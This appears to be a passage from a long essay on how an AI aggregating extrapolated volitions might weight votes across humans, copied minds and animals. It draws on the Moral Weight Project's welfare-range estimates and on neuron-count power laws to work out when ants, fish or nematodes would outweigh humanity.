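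The AI could stop a person from outvoting others by copying himself if it counted distinct information instead of individuals. The distinct information in all his copies would fit into the space of a few hundred minds, so they would get at most a few hundred votes. Ants would probably also get far fewer votes than under one ant, one vote. If all the ants of a species had the same volition and the AI counted it once, ants would have about fifteen thousand votes, one for each named species.

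That would also penalize agreement among humans. CEV relies on people's wishes converging as they learn more, and it would be perverse if a billion people lost nearly all their weight by coming to agree. Another objection is that similar wishes aren't always the same wish. Dr. Evil's copies presumably all want the world run the way Dr. Evil likes, so one outcome would satisfy them all, whereas two drowning ants each want to be rescued, and rescuing one doesn't satisfy the other.

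It seems reasonable, then, to be suspicious of copied opinions about how the whole world should go, but to count each creature's wishes about its own life separately. This would limit the influence of a trillion Dr. Evils but do much less about competition for land, where each of 2×10¹⁶ ants has its own needs.

Commenters on Wei Dai's story also looked for a principled difference between copying yourself and having descendants. One considered defining the base by the population of an earlier year, such as 2000, but saw no reason to choose that year over 1900 or an even earlier one. Another suggested ignoring population changes that someone had caused on purpose. Neither idea would reduce the ants' vote, because ants also vastly outnumbered humans in 1900 and nobody made them numerous on purpose.

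### Who decides which new voters come into existence?

Dr. Evil makes his voters before the AI starts counting, but an AI could also make voters afterwards. Moret would therefore count only beings that exist when the AI decides. If the AI had to fulfill the volitions of all the beings that would exist after it acts, it could fulfill nearly all of them by creating enormous numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes, such as for a certain light to stay on, and leaving the light on.

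Under Moret's rule, the AI gains nothing by planning to satisfy minds that don't exist yet. It creates them only if the existing volitions favour doing so, and Moret argues that these volitions would reflect enough understanding of the system not to favour adding a large number of easily satisfied minds.

But the rule doesn't prevent a majority from enlarging itself. If extrapolated ants wanted more ants, they could vote to create them, and the new ants would vote in the next round. The electorate would also grow without such a vote, because ants reproduce.

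The rule also depends on voters understanding what they are voting for. An ant whose whole volition is "make this stop hurting" wouldn't see the danger in creating a huge number of new digital minds. It would have no reason to want them either, so humans could decide the matter, unless the plan included some small benefit for ants. If the AI adds up scaled utilities, even a tiny benefit for ants could outweigh the opposition of every human. An ant that understood the trade might turn it down, but it would be a much more complicated voter than the ant Dearnaley's society could support for ten cents a year.

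## How do researchers compare an insect's capacity for welfare with a human's?

A designer who wanted to give an ant less than a full vote might argue that an ant has less at stake. Its worst pain may be much milder than a human's, if it feels pain at all. Nobody can measure directly how strongly an animal feels, so researchers look for traits that probably accompany strong feelings and check which species have them. The most thorough attempt is the Moral Weight Project, which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, carried out mainly in 2021 and 2022. Its middle estimates put a chicken's capacity for welfare at about a third of a human's, and a black soldier fly's at a little over 1%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the chicken runs from a five-hundredth of the human figure to nearly nine tenths.

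### What a welfare range measures

The project assumes hedonism, the view that how well a life goes depends only on its pleasant and unpleasant experiences. It also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, which not every ethical theory accepts. It estimates the welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a given time. Humans have a range of 1, and every other species gets a fraction of that. The top of the human range is the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably well below the most intense pleasure a human can feel.

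Suppose a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and that half of each range is good and half is bad. In a conventional cage she is halfway to her worst possible state, and in a cage-free barn she is a quarter of the way there. Moving her to the barn gains her a quarter of the bad half of her range, which equals 2.5% of the good half of a human's. Keeping forty hens in the barn instead of cages for a year would then do as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life.

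A welfare range describes how intense feelings can be at one moment. Lives also differ in length, so a hen's range alone doesn't show that ten hens are worth one human. If an animal with a range of 0.5 lives for 10 years and a human lives for 80, the animal's capacity for welfare over its whole life is one sixteenth of the human's. Rethink Priorities thinks these lifetime totals seldom matter in practice, because most decisions are about how much suffering a reform would prevent. Moret's scheme gives votes to whoever is alive at the time, so a momentary range would suit it better than a lifetime total.

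### Over 90 traits, many of them unknown

The researchers chose the traits by starting from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. An animal may use feelings to judge how good or bad something is for it, to compare options on a common scale, or to learn what to repeat and what to avoid. If so, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complicated decisions or have more varied emotions may also be capable of stronger feelings. This link is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it.

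Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* describes how a team of eleven, including philosophers, entomologists, fish specialists and a veterinarian, looked for evidence of over 90 traits in 11 farmed species. The traits included parental care, anxiety-like behavior, and reversal learning, which is the ability to switch to a new behavior when the old one stops bringing a reward. If nobody had studied a trait in a species, the team looked for studies of its family and then its order, and used those results if they seemed likely to carry over. The team graded each trait as "likely no", "lean no", "unknown", "lean yes" or "likely yes".

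The grades depended on how strict each reviewer was. At first, honeybees got a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C), while pigs got a "lean no". The team then found that the reviewers had held the two species to different standards, and raised the pigs' grade to "lean yes". Other reviewers later rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes", but never changed a yes to a no or the reverse.

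The reviewers often marked traits as unknown, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits. They rarely found evidence that an animal lacked a trait, partly because few people had looked. As academics, they were also trained not to say that an animal has or lacks a trait without good evidence, even when asked only which way they lean.

### From traits to a fraction of the human range

Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned these grades into numbers. A computer program simulated 10,000 versions of each species. If pigs were graded "likely yes" for a trait, the program picked a probability between 75% and 100% and used it to decide at random whether a given version had the trait. It treated unknown traits as absent, which lowers the scores of little-studied species. Traits the team was confident about counted five times as much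 as the others.

The program then added up each version's traits and compared the total with a human's, assuming that humans have every trait on the list. If an animal scores half as much as a human, a model that compares the totals directly gives it a welfare range of 0.5, while a model that cubes them first gives it 0.125. Another model divides the score for pleasure and pain by the score for cognition, so an animal that feels a lot and thinks little can have a greater range than a human.

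Rethink Priorities dropped several other models. It left out the Equality Model, which gives all sentient species the same welfare range, because critics could have accused the team of biasing the results in favor of animals. A model based on quantitative measurements was missing too much data, and two more needed assumptions beyond the project's own. That left eight models based on the trait table. The team added a ninth, which sets an animal's range equal to its neuron count divided by a human's, and gave all nine equal weight.

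The team then made two adjustments. The first was for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do. A possible sign of this is the flicker-fusion frequency, the speed at which a flashing light starts to look steady. An earlier Rethink Priorities study estimated a chance of about 70% that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and a chance of about 40% that flicker fusion roughly tracks that rate. The team multiplied these to get a 28% chance that flicker fusion matters. If an animal's frequency is twice a human's, a 28% chance of doubling its welfare range raises the expected range by 28%.

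The other adjustment multiplies the range by the probability that the animal is sentient. Duffy started from estimates three researchers published in 2019 and raised or lowered them by comparing each animal's traits with the things human brains sometimes do unconsciously. If people can learn a simple association without being aware of it, then a fly learning one is little evidence that the fly is aware. A formula reduced the effect of this comparison by an amount Duffy calls somewhat arbitrary. The median probabilities were 97% for pigs, 42% for bees, 33% for salmon, 22% for black soldier flies and 4% for silkworms.

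The table gives the results for eight of the species as fractions of the human range. A zero means the figure was too small to show at three decimal places.

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
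| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The very low figures at the bottom of these intervals come from a single model, which uses neuron counts. When Duffy left that model out, the 5th percentile for pigs was 0.199. Including it lowered the figure to 0.005, which is the number of neurons in a pig divided by the number in a human. The median hardly moved, because neuron count is only one of nine models. So these intervals mostly show how much the models disagree. Duffy also warns that they leave out doubt about the method as a whole.

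Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but kept the result because it saw no principled way to correct it. Much of the difference seems to come from the probability of sentience. The 2019 estimates didn't cover salmon, so Duffy used the ones for crabs. Dividing each median range by the median probability of sentience roughly undoes the adjustment for sentience, and gives about 0.17 for both bees and salmon.

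The organisation calls all these numbers placeholders but is more confident in some broader claims. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. It is 60% confident that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates' ranges.

### Could researchers just count neurons?

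A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million. If capacity for welfare were proportional to neurons, a human's would be 390 times a chicken's. This method is much simpler than grading 90 traits, and it produces very different estimates for small animals. By neuron count, a pig's welfare range is about a hundredth of the project's median for pigs, and a shrimp's is about a thirty-thousandth of the median for shrimp.

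Adam Shriver examined the idea for the project and sees some advantages in using neuron counts. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, he writes that researchers can in principle measure them, that they correlate to some extent with cognitive abilities that may matter morally, and that using them is clearly better than ignoring animals altogether. But someone still has to explain why more neurons should mean more welfare. In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Shriver considers the three explanations he finds most promising and rejects each as a reason to rely on neuron counts alone.

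Shriver doubts both parts of the argument that more neurons make an animal more intelligent and that more intelligent animals matter more. How much information a brain can process also depends on how its neurons are connected, how far apart they are and how quickly they can fire again, and some of these factors favor small brains. People don't usually think that a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even make pain easier to bear, since a person in pain can remind herself that it will soon be over.

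Another idea is that more neurons produce more feeling. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in a particular region, but others have found more pain in people with less brain volume in pain-related areas. After hundreds of brain-imaging experiments on pain, neuroscientists still can't reliably tell from a scan whether someone is feeling it. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

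The remaining explanation is that each ability that bears on welfare requires some minimum number of neurons, so an animal with more neurons should have more of these abilities. Shriver accepts that there are minimums, but they can be low. Bees have relatively few neurons, yet they can recognise with one sense an object they know through another, and they appear to play. Shriver argues that if the abilities are what matter, researchers should test for them directly. He would keep neuron counts as one measure among many.

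This is a good argument against using neuron counts to measure feeling, but a much weaker defence of the high figures for insects. A bee's flexible behavior doesn't tell us how strongly the bee feels, and Shriver's point that intelligence and intensity of feeling need not go together applies equally to the many cognitive traits in the project's own table. Nobody has shown either that feelings grow in proportion to neurons or that a tiny brain can produce feelings a tenth as strong as ours.

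### Which animal sets the scale?

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a hen's welfare range equals a human's and a 50% chance that it is only a hundredth as large. If you fix the human's range at 1, the hen's is either 1 or 0.01. The average is 0.505, so two hens count for about as much as one human. If you instead fix the hen's range at 1, the human's is either 1 or 100. The average is 50.5, so it takes about 50 hens to match one human. Your beliefs about hens and humans are the same in both cases, but a hen counts for about 25 times less in the second.

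This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. In the original puzzle, you hold one of two sealed envelopes, and one contains twice as much money as the other. The envelope you don't hold seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times your amount. Switching therefore seems worthwhile, but the same reasoning would then apply to switching back.

Averaging goes wrong here because the unit may change size between possibilities. The right expected weight would be 0.505 if you knew exactly how intense human feelings were and were unsure only about hens, but it would be the lower figure if you knew exactly how intense a hen's feelings were and were unsure only about humans. In practice, people are unsure how feeling depends on brains in general, so their uncertainty covers both species.

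The usual reason for fixing the human value is that people know human pain firsthand. A headache is as bad as it is whichever theory of consciousness is true, so the uncertainty must be about the hen. A critic can reply that having a headache doesn't tell you how much feeling it contains on a scale that also covers hens. If feeling grows with the number of neurons, a human headache may contain far more of it than if all brains felt equally strongly, but the headache would be just as familiar either way.

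Fixing the animal's range as the unit also has a serious problem. If a hen isn't sentient, her range may be zero, which would make a human's range infinite as a multiple of hers. Any chance of this, however small, would make the human's expected weight infinite.

Medians avoid this problem. If the median for a chicken is 0.332 when the human is fixed at 1, the median for a human is about 3 (1 divided by 0.332) when the chicken is fixed at 1. But a median doesn't reflect how far away the other possibilities are, and maximising expected welfare requires the mean. Duffy's mean for shrimp is 0.19, about six times the median. Anyone turning these estimates into weights must therefore first decide which kind of average to use and, for means, which species to hold fixed.

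### Choices that may have favoured animals

Nick Laing, who runs an organisation that works on human welfare, argued in October 2024 that the project had favoured animals at several important points. He couldn't find anyone on the team who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight. The team had also assumed hedonism, given little weight to neuron counts, and scored a pig that shows anxiety the same as a human who does, although the human's anxiety might be more intense. Laing estimated that different choices could have made the medians 5 to 500 times lower, though he didn't say that any of the team's choices was wrong.

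Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, replied that the question is whether the choices were wrong, whichever side they helped. He also pointed to choices that went against animals. The team gave them no credit for senses that humans lack, such as the ability to detect magnetic fields, and treated every unknown trait as absent. Laing doubts that reversing these choices would change the results by more than a factor of two.

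The choice of hedonism probably matters less than the method of scoring. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on other theories too, so switching theories should change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. That is still a large change for a decision that depends on exact weights, but it is much smaller than the difference between the project's estimate for shrimp and the estimate based on neurons.

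How much neuron counts could lower the results depends on how you combine them with the other models. If you take an ordinary weighted average of the pig's median, 0.515, and its neuron fraction, 0.005, you have to put about 91% of the weight on neurons to reduce the result to a tenth of 0.515. Fischer similarly told Laing that giving neurons considerably more weight wouldn't change much. A geometric average, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, produces about the same reduction with equal weights. It also gives the same answer whichever species you hold fixed, although it doesn't work when a range is exactly zero. Laing's largest reductions therefore require either putting nearly all the weight on neurons or using a different kind of average.

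Laing's objection to the scoring is harder to answer. He noticed that multiplying the share of behavioral traits an animal has by its probability of sentience gives a number close to its published median. On this rule, an animal with a tenth of the traits and an even chance of being sentient would get 0.05. To get a millionth, it would need almost none of the traits or almost no chance of being sentient. Laing wrote in *Is now the time to add to RP's great work?* that this way of scoring makes very small weights unlikely. The project's finding that species differ fairly little is therefore partly a result of its scoring method.

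In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer argues that even if the method gave chickens and humans roughly equal welfare ranges, that alone wouldn't discredit the assumptions behind the estimate. If welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, a human's ability to write novels or plan for retirement matters only insofar as it makes feelings stronger. Human intuitions about how much a chicken can feel may also be unreliable, especially when people can see what they might have to give up if the answer is high. This is some reason not to dismiss a high estimate, but it isn't independent evidence for one.

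### What the book changed

Fischer edited a book about the project, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024). In *New Open Access Book*, he writes that the book keeps the same basic method but explains it more clearly, defends it better and discusses its limits more fully. The main result, in his summary, is that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human pains.

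The book uses three models instead of nine and brings back the Equality Model. A simple count of 48 traits gets 60% of the weight, a neurophysiological model gets 30%, and the Equality Model gets 10%. The neurophysiological model is based on how many neurons an animal has, how densely they are packed, and how many are in the parts of the brain that combine information from the senses. Because the Equality Model is included at 10%, any animal that is certainly sentient gets a range of at least 0.1, however simple it is. If its chance of being sentient is one in five, it gets at least 0.02.

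The new estimates are about 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp, 0.08 for shrimp and 0.07 for black soldier flies. The figures for shrimp and flies are well above the earlier medians of 0.031 and 0.013. Silkworms, which are larvae, are no longer included. Fischer had regarded adult insects as the limit of what the method could handle.

Several criticisms in James Brobin's *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026) still apply to this version. Brobin objects that the count treats traits as either present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, for example, but bonobos probably have a much more complicated social life. A species can also score low just because nobody has studied it. The scores also depend on the length of the list, since listing 5,000 narrow abilities instead of 48 would probably increase the gap between cognitively sophisticated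 animals and the rest.

Brobin also questions simply adding the traits together. If some traits multiply each other's effects, each additional trait should raise the range by more than the one before. An animal with half the traits might then have a hundredth of the range, and nothing in the trait table would rule this out.

Fischer replied in June 2026 that he agreed with all these limitations, but that correcting them wouldn't always move the estimates in the same direction. Better information about neglected species would raise the estimates for some animals, such as fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower them. He doesn't know which effect would be larger. He called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own, and said people should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

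Fischer thinks the models make sense only alongside a general argument. If welfare is pleasure and pain, he expects species to differ fairly little, and he thinks anyone who proposes a large difference must justify it. Much of the disagreement is about this burden of proof. Someone might instead start by expecting a fly, which has roughly one neuron for every 250,000 in a human, to feel far less than a human does. That person could accept every entry in the trait table and still give the fly a minute welfare range. The evidence so far is too weak to settle which starting point is better, so the weights largely depend on which one a researcher chooses.

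Vasco Grilo, who has written a lot about comparing welfare across species, showed how much depends on this. In a June 2026 comment on Brobin's article, he fitted a curve to the book's estimates:

welfare range = (neurons as a fraction of a human's)^0.188

With this exponent, an animal with a tenth as many neurons as another has a range only about a third smaller. For a shrimp, which has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, the formula gives 0.07, close to the book's estimate. An exponent of 1 would make the range proportional to the number of neurons, so the shrimp's range would be a millionth of a human's. Grilo considers exponents from 0 to 2 reasonable, which puts the shrimp's range anywhere from equal to a human's to a millionth of a millionth of it. The good fit doesn't show that neurons determine welfare, because the book covers few species, and many other features, such as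 brain mass, increase with the number of neurons.

Other researchers are cautious about comparing species. Heather Browning's *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2022) concludes that every available method is imperfect and that the best choice depends on the purpose. Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* describes a framework for assessing animal welfare. Scaling between species is an optional last step, so users can estimate an animal's suffering without comparing it with a human's.

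Laing wants a new team, including people who are sceptical about animals' moral worth, to start again without relying on the original work. Fischer would prefer a large collaboration and would like to reanalyse the project's data with a Bayesian model, which starts with explicit probabilities and updates them on the evidence. He says a lack of funding has delayed this.

### Animals outside the method

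Fischer and Duffy have both said the Moral Weight Project's method isn't suitable for nematodes. Duffy's reason is that it was designed for animals with complex brains or nervous systems. She did estimate the probability that *C. elegans*, the best-studied nematode, is sentient. The median was 0.4%, but the mean was 6.8%, largely because she had taken one researcher's verdict of "probably not" to mean a chance of 10% to 35%. She later said lower figures would be more appropriate.

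The project didn't publish welfare ranges for mites, springtails or ants either, although Duffy put the median probability that ants are sentient at 23%. To give these animals weights, someone would have to extend the method or use a formula such as Grilo's, whose result depends almost entirely on the exponent. An exponent of 0.188 gives a nematode with 302 neurons a welfare range of about 0.026, twice the project's original median for black soldier flies, while an exponent of 1 gives it less than four billionths.

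## Do capacity weights keep humans from being outweighed?

Most capacity weights don't keep humans from being outweighed. Capacity weighting sets a being's voting weight by some feature of its mind or nervous system, such as its welfare range or number of neurons. Under the Moral Weight Project's middle estimates, the world's ants would together have about 31,000 times humanity's weight. Under weighting by neurons, ants would have about seven times humanity's weight, and soil nematodes 186 times. Humans outweigh these animals only if weight rises faster than the number of neurons, and a small change in how much faster determines whether humans have very little influence or nearly all of it.

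### How small would an animal's weight have to be?

A group's break-even weight is the weight per animal at which the whole group counts as much as humanity. It equals the number of humans divided by the number of animals. For wild fish it is about 8×10⁻⁶, or one vote for every 120,000 fish. For ants it is about 4×10⁻⁷, for soil arthropods 8×10⁻¹⁰, and for soil nematodes 2×10⁻¹¹, or one vote for every 53 billion worms.

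Each of these figures compares one group with humanity. If fish, soil arthropods and nematodes all had their break-even weights at once, each group would have as much total weight as humanity, and humans would hold a quarter of the total.

Published welfare ranges are much larger than this. The median for salmon is 0.056, and at that weight 10¹⁵ wild fish would count as much as 6,700 humanities. The project left out ants, so black soldier flies have to stand in for them. That seems fair, since Duffy put the two insects' chances of being sentient within two percentage points of each other. The median for the flies is 0.013, at which the ants would count as much as about 31,000 humanities. Bees are more closely related to ants, and using their median of 0.071 would raise the ants' total to 171,000.

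Wild fish and ants would each outweigh humans even if these estimates were far too high. Laing thought that different choices might have made the project's medians up to 500 times lower. After a cut that large, wild fish would still have 13 times humanity's total weight, and ants 63 times.

Doubt about sentience doesn't do much to keep humans from being outweighed either, unless it is extreme. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the chance of sentience below 1% for any of the invertebrates it studied. If ants had a 1% chance of being sentient and otherwise resembled the flies, together they would still count for about 1,400 times as much as humanity. That chance would have to fall to roughly one in 140,000 for ants and humans to count equally.

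### Logarithms and square roots

Someone who finds these weights too generous might prefer a formula based on the size of the nervous system. In an online Q&A in 2015, a reader asked the philosopher William MacAskill whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses, and he chose the horses. His best guess at the time was that an animal's importance increases with the logarithm of its neural mass, so a much larger brain counts for only slightly more.

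The logarithm of brain mass is a flawed capacity weight because it depends on the unit of measurement. A human brain has a mass of about 1,350 grams and a chicken's about 4. Measured in grams, a human counts for about five times as much as a chicken, but in milligrams only 1.7 times as much. In grams, an insect would get a negative weight.

Dearnaley tried weighting each vote by the logarithm of the voter's number of synapses, the connections between neurons, which are a natural unit to count. He chose the logarithm because artificial neural networks seem to improve by about the same amount each time their size doubles. A human has around 10¹⁴ synapses and an ant around 10⁸, so on a base-10 scale a human gets 14 units and an ant gets 8. All the ants together would then outweigh humanity by 1.4 million to one, compared with 2.4 million to one if each individual had one vote, so the formula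 removes less than half of their advantage. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't change these ratios. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, which would give its vote more than a quarter of the weight of a human's vote.

In 2015 Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about comparing brains of different sizes, used MacAskill's answer to test several formulas on farm animals and insects. He assumed 100,000 neurons for a typical insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow. If weight is the logarithm of neuron count, a chicken counts for only 1.7 insects and a cow for 1.9. If weight is the square root, the figures are 45 and 173, and if it is proportional to neuron count, they are 2,000 and 30,000. But most farmed land animals are chickens, and there are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal, so the insects have more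 total weight under all three formulas.

Shulman addressed people who liked logarithms or square roots because these gave cattle modestly more weight than chickens. Most of those people also thought that farming mattered mainly for its effects on the farmed animals, not on the wild insects in the fields. He argued that they had to give up one of these views. MacAskill soon considered insects and decided that logarithms fitted his intuitions poorly.

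Anyone who chooses a formula by thinking about cows, chickens and humans has the same problem. Those animals differ in number by small factors, so almost any gentle formula gives results that look sensible until you multiply by 10¹⁶ or more.

### What if every neuron had the same weight?

By 2022 MacAskill had moved to a steeper rule. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports that he suggested weighting animals' interests by neuron count, as a rough measure of their capacity for wellbeing. He gave 50,000 neurons for a beetle, 200 million for a chicken and 80 billion for a human. Under this rule, a chicken's interests count for a four-hundredth as much as a human's, and a beetle's for less than a millionth.

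MacAskill compared the total neurons of humans, farmed animals and wild fish, but left out arthropods and nematodes. *Is improving the welfare of arthropods and nematodes underrated?* adds them to his table, where they account for most of the neurons.

The reference populations give the same result. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, so on this rule an ant's weight is roughly 3×10⁻⁶. That is seven times its break-even weight, so ants together would outweigh humans seven to one. Neuron counts vary by ant species, but 250,000 looks reasonable. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 200,000 in fruit flies and between 218,000 and 226,000 in three kinds of mosquito. With Shulman's lower figure of 100,000, ants would still outweigh humans by nearly three to one. The number of ants is less certain. If there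 were only 10¹⁵, the lowest estimate, humans would outweigh them by almost three to one.

The uncertainty about the number of ants makes little difference, however, because nematodes have far more neurons in total. At 302 neurons each, 4.4×10²⁰ nematodes have 186 times as many neurons as all humans combined. Wild fish have 14 times as many as all humans if each fish has about 10 million, as an adult zebrafish does.

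Weighting by neuron count would give very little weight to the farm animals that people most often want to protect. In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Grilo (2025) gives figures for cattle, chickens, and farmed fish, shrimps and insects that add up to less than 2% of humanity's neurons. Chickens account for about half of that. In a conflict between people and hens, people would hold more than 99% of the weight, but nematodes would outweigh both combined.

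Neuron weights remove Yudkowsky's original worry about mammals, as long as only living animals count. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a philosophical study of how background populations affect moral choices, applies a similar discount to every mammal that has lived since the dinosaurs died out. It assumes that 100 billion mammals were alive at any time over 66 million years, and that each had as many neurons in its cerebral cortex as a mouse, 1/2,875 of the human number. After the discount, these mammals are equivalent to about 2.3×10¹³ human lives of 100 years each, thousands of times the present human population. But nearly all of them are dead, and Moret's scheme gives votes only to the living. On the same assumptions, 100 billion living mammals would have 1/240 of humanity's weight, and a trillion would have 1/24.

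### How steep would the formula have to be?

A power law includes equal votes and neuron-proportional votes as special cases, and also covers everything between and beyond them. If an animal has *n* neurons and a human has *N*, the animal's weight is

weight = (n/N)ᵃ

When the exponent *a* is 0, every animal has a full vote. An exponent of 0.5 gives square-root weighting, and 1 makes weight proportional to neurons. With *P* animals and *H* humans, the two groups are level when

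P × (n/N)ᵃ = H

Rearranging gives (N/n)ᵃ = P/H, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the break-even exponent:

a = ln(P/H) / ln(N/n)

There are 2.4 million ants per human, and a human has 344,000 times as many neurons as an ant. The break-even exponent for ants is the ratio of the natural logs of these numbers, 14.70/12.75, or about 1.15. For nematodes it is 24.69/19.47, or about 1.27. For fish it is slightly higher, about 1.29, because a fish has many more neurons than a nematode. The fish figure is the least certain, since it would drop to about 1.04 if there were only a tenth as many fish.

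The table shows each group's total weight as a multiple of humanity's at different exponents, and the human share of the combined weight. The neuron counts for mites (2,750) and springtails (6,000) are guesses that Grilo got from Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table leaves out termites and other soil insects, and including them would reduce the human share a little.

| Exponent | Wild fish | Ants | Mites and springtails | Nematodes | Human share |
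|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.188 | 22,000 | 220,000 | 47 million | 1.4 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,300 | 4,100 | 240,000 | 3.1 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 186 | 0.4% |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.000003 | 0.0000007 | 99.8% |

Humans reach half of the combined weight at an exponent of about 1.35. Grilo's fit to Fischer's estimates, which explains about 79% of their variance, gives a much lower exponent of 0.188. His own best guess is 0.5. With either of his exponents, human votes would have practically no effect in a vote between only humans and soil animals.

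Grilo also calculated the exponent at which humans overtake animals, but he was comparing total welfare, so he multiplied each group's weight by a guess about how good or bad its members' lives are. He assumed that the average human life is 88.5% as good as a fully happy one. He gave soil animals −25%, meaning that their lives are mildly bad, and farmed shrimps −877%. If the minus signs are ignored, humans overtake farmed animals at an exponent of 0.61. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* puts the crossing point for soil animals at about 1.25. Grilo gave 1.17 in a separate comment, but the study's numbers reproduce 1.25.

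If votes are weighted by capacity, they shouldn't depend on how well an animal's life is going, so a hen shouldn't get a larger say because her cage is worse. Leaving out Grilo's quality-of-life figures and keeping his other inputs moves the crossing points to about 0.42 for farmed animals and 1.32 for soil animals. His guesses about misery therefore make a moderate difference, and they shift the two crossing points in opposite directions.

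### Could a human neuron count for more than a worm's?

An exponent of 1 gives every neuron the same weight, whichever animal it belongs to. Nematodes have 186 times as many neurons in total as humans, so humans match their total weight only if a neuron in a human brain counts 186 times as much as one in a nematode, which requires an exponent of 1.27.

One argument for a steeper formula is that an exponent below 1 gives two half-brains more weight than one whole brain. At 0.5, the two halves together would have the weight of 1.4 people, and at 0.188, a brain divided into a million equal pieces would have the weight of about 75,000. A commenter on Shulman's analysis thought this was backwards, because separating a brain into single neurons clearly destroys whatever made it matter, and concluded that weight has to rise faster than the number of neurons.

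Brian Tomasik replied that a smaller division might work differently. If surgeons could move half of a person's brain into another body, many people would think the two resulting people mattered more in total than the original, even if both had serious cognitive disabilities. Shulman objected that this also doubles the number of bodies and relationships, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the brain.

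The commenter is right that a heap of disconnected neurons has no claim to votes. But an ant's brain is a complete brain that can control an ant, not a fragment of a larger one, and the commenter's argument doesn't show how much such a brain should count. The argument is a reason to care about how neurons work together, which no exponent applied to a neuron count can capture.

Counting synapses is a more natural way to get a steeper formula, because human neurons have many more connections each than a nematode's. If weight were proportional to synapses, Dearnaley's round figures would give ants about 2.4 times humanity's total weight and nematodes about 4 times, equivalent to exponents of roughly 1.1 and 1.2. Humans would still be outweighed, but not overwhelmingly. These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of several, since the synapse counts for humans and ants are only rough powers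 of ten. Someone would also have to explain why synapses should determine votes when Shriver found no good reason to think that neurons do.

### A tenth either way

Near the crossing point, small changes in the exponent have large effects. Adding 0.1 to it divides the nematodes' total weight by seven, the ants' by 3.6 and the fishes' by 2.5. The nematodes' total falls most because they have the fewest neurons relative to a human.

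Suppose only humans and nematodes had votes. Humans would have 3.6% of the weight at an exponent of 1.1, 21% at 1.2, 65% at 1.3 and 93% at 1.4. If the two groups divided land by weighted Nash bargaining, and each wanted as much as possible, humans would get those same percentages of it. If the AI maximized the sum of weighted utilities instead, humans would get nothing at an exponent of 1.26 and everything at 1.28.

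Once the exponent is well past the threshold, the animals get very little weight. At an exponent of 2, all the world's nematodes together would have the same weight as about 5,400 people, and all its ants the same weight as about 170,000. Humans and nematodes each keep at least 1% of the combined weight only when the exponent is between about 1.03 and 1.50, which is about a quarter of the range from 0 to 2 that Grilo's study covers.

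No experiment could currently distinguish an exponent of 1.2 from one of 1.3. Researchers can fit the curve only to estimates like Fischer's, and those estimates suggest a far lower exponent. A designer who picked 1.3 would most likely do so because of the vote it produces.

### The elephant problem

Exponents above 1 also give some animals more votes than a human. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) reported that the brain of one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. An elephant would therefore get three votes if weight were proportional to neurons, four at the break-even exponent for nematodes, and nearly nine at an exponent of 2.

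Elephants wouldn't outvote humanity, because there are only a few hundred thousand of them. But many people favour capacity weights because they expect humans to rank highest, and the formula that keeps worms from outvoting humans also widens each elephant's lead over each human.

An obvious reply is that most of those neurons do the wrong sort of work to justify extra votes. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. They suggested that elephants may need so many there to control the trunk and process very low-pitched calls. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* also raises a possible link to the trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle.

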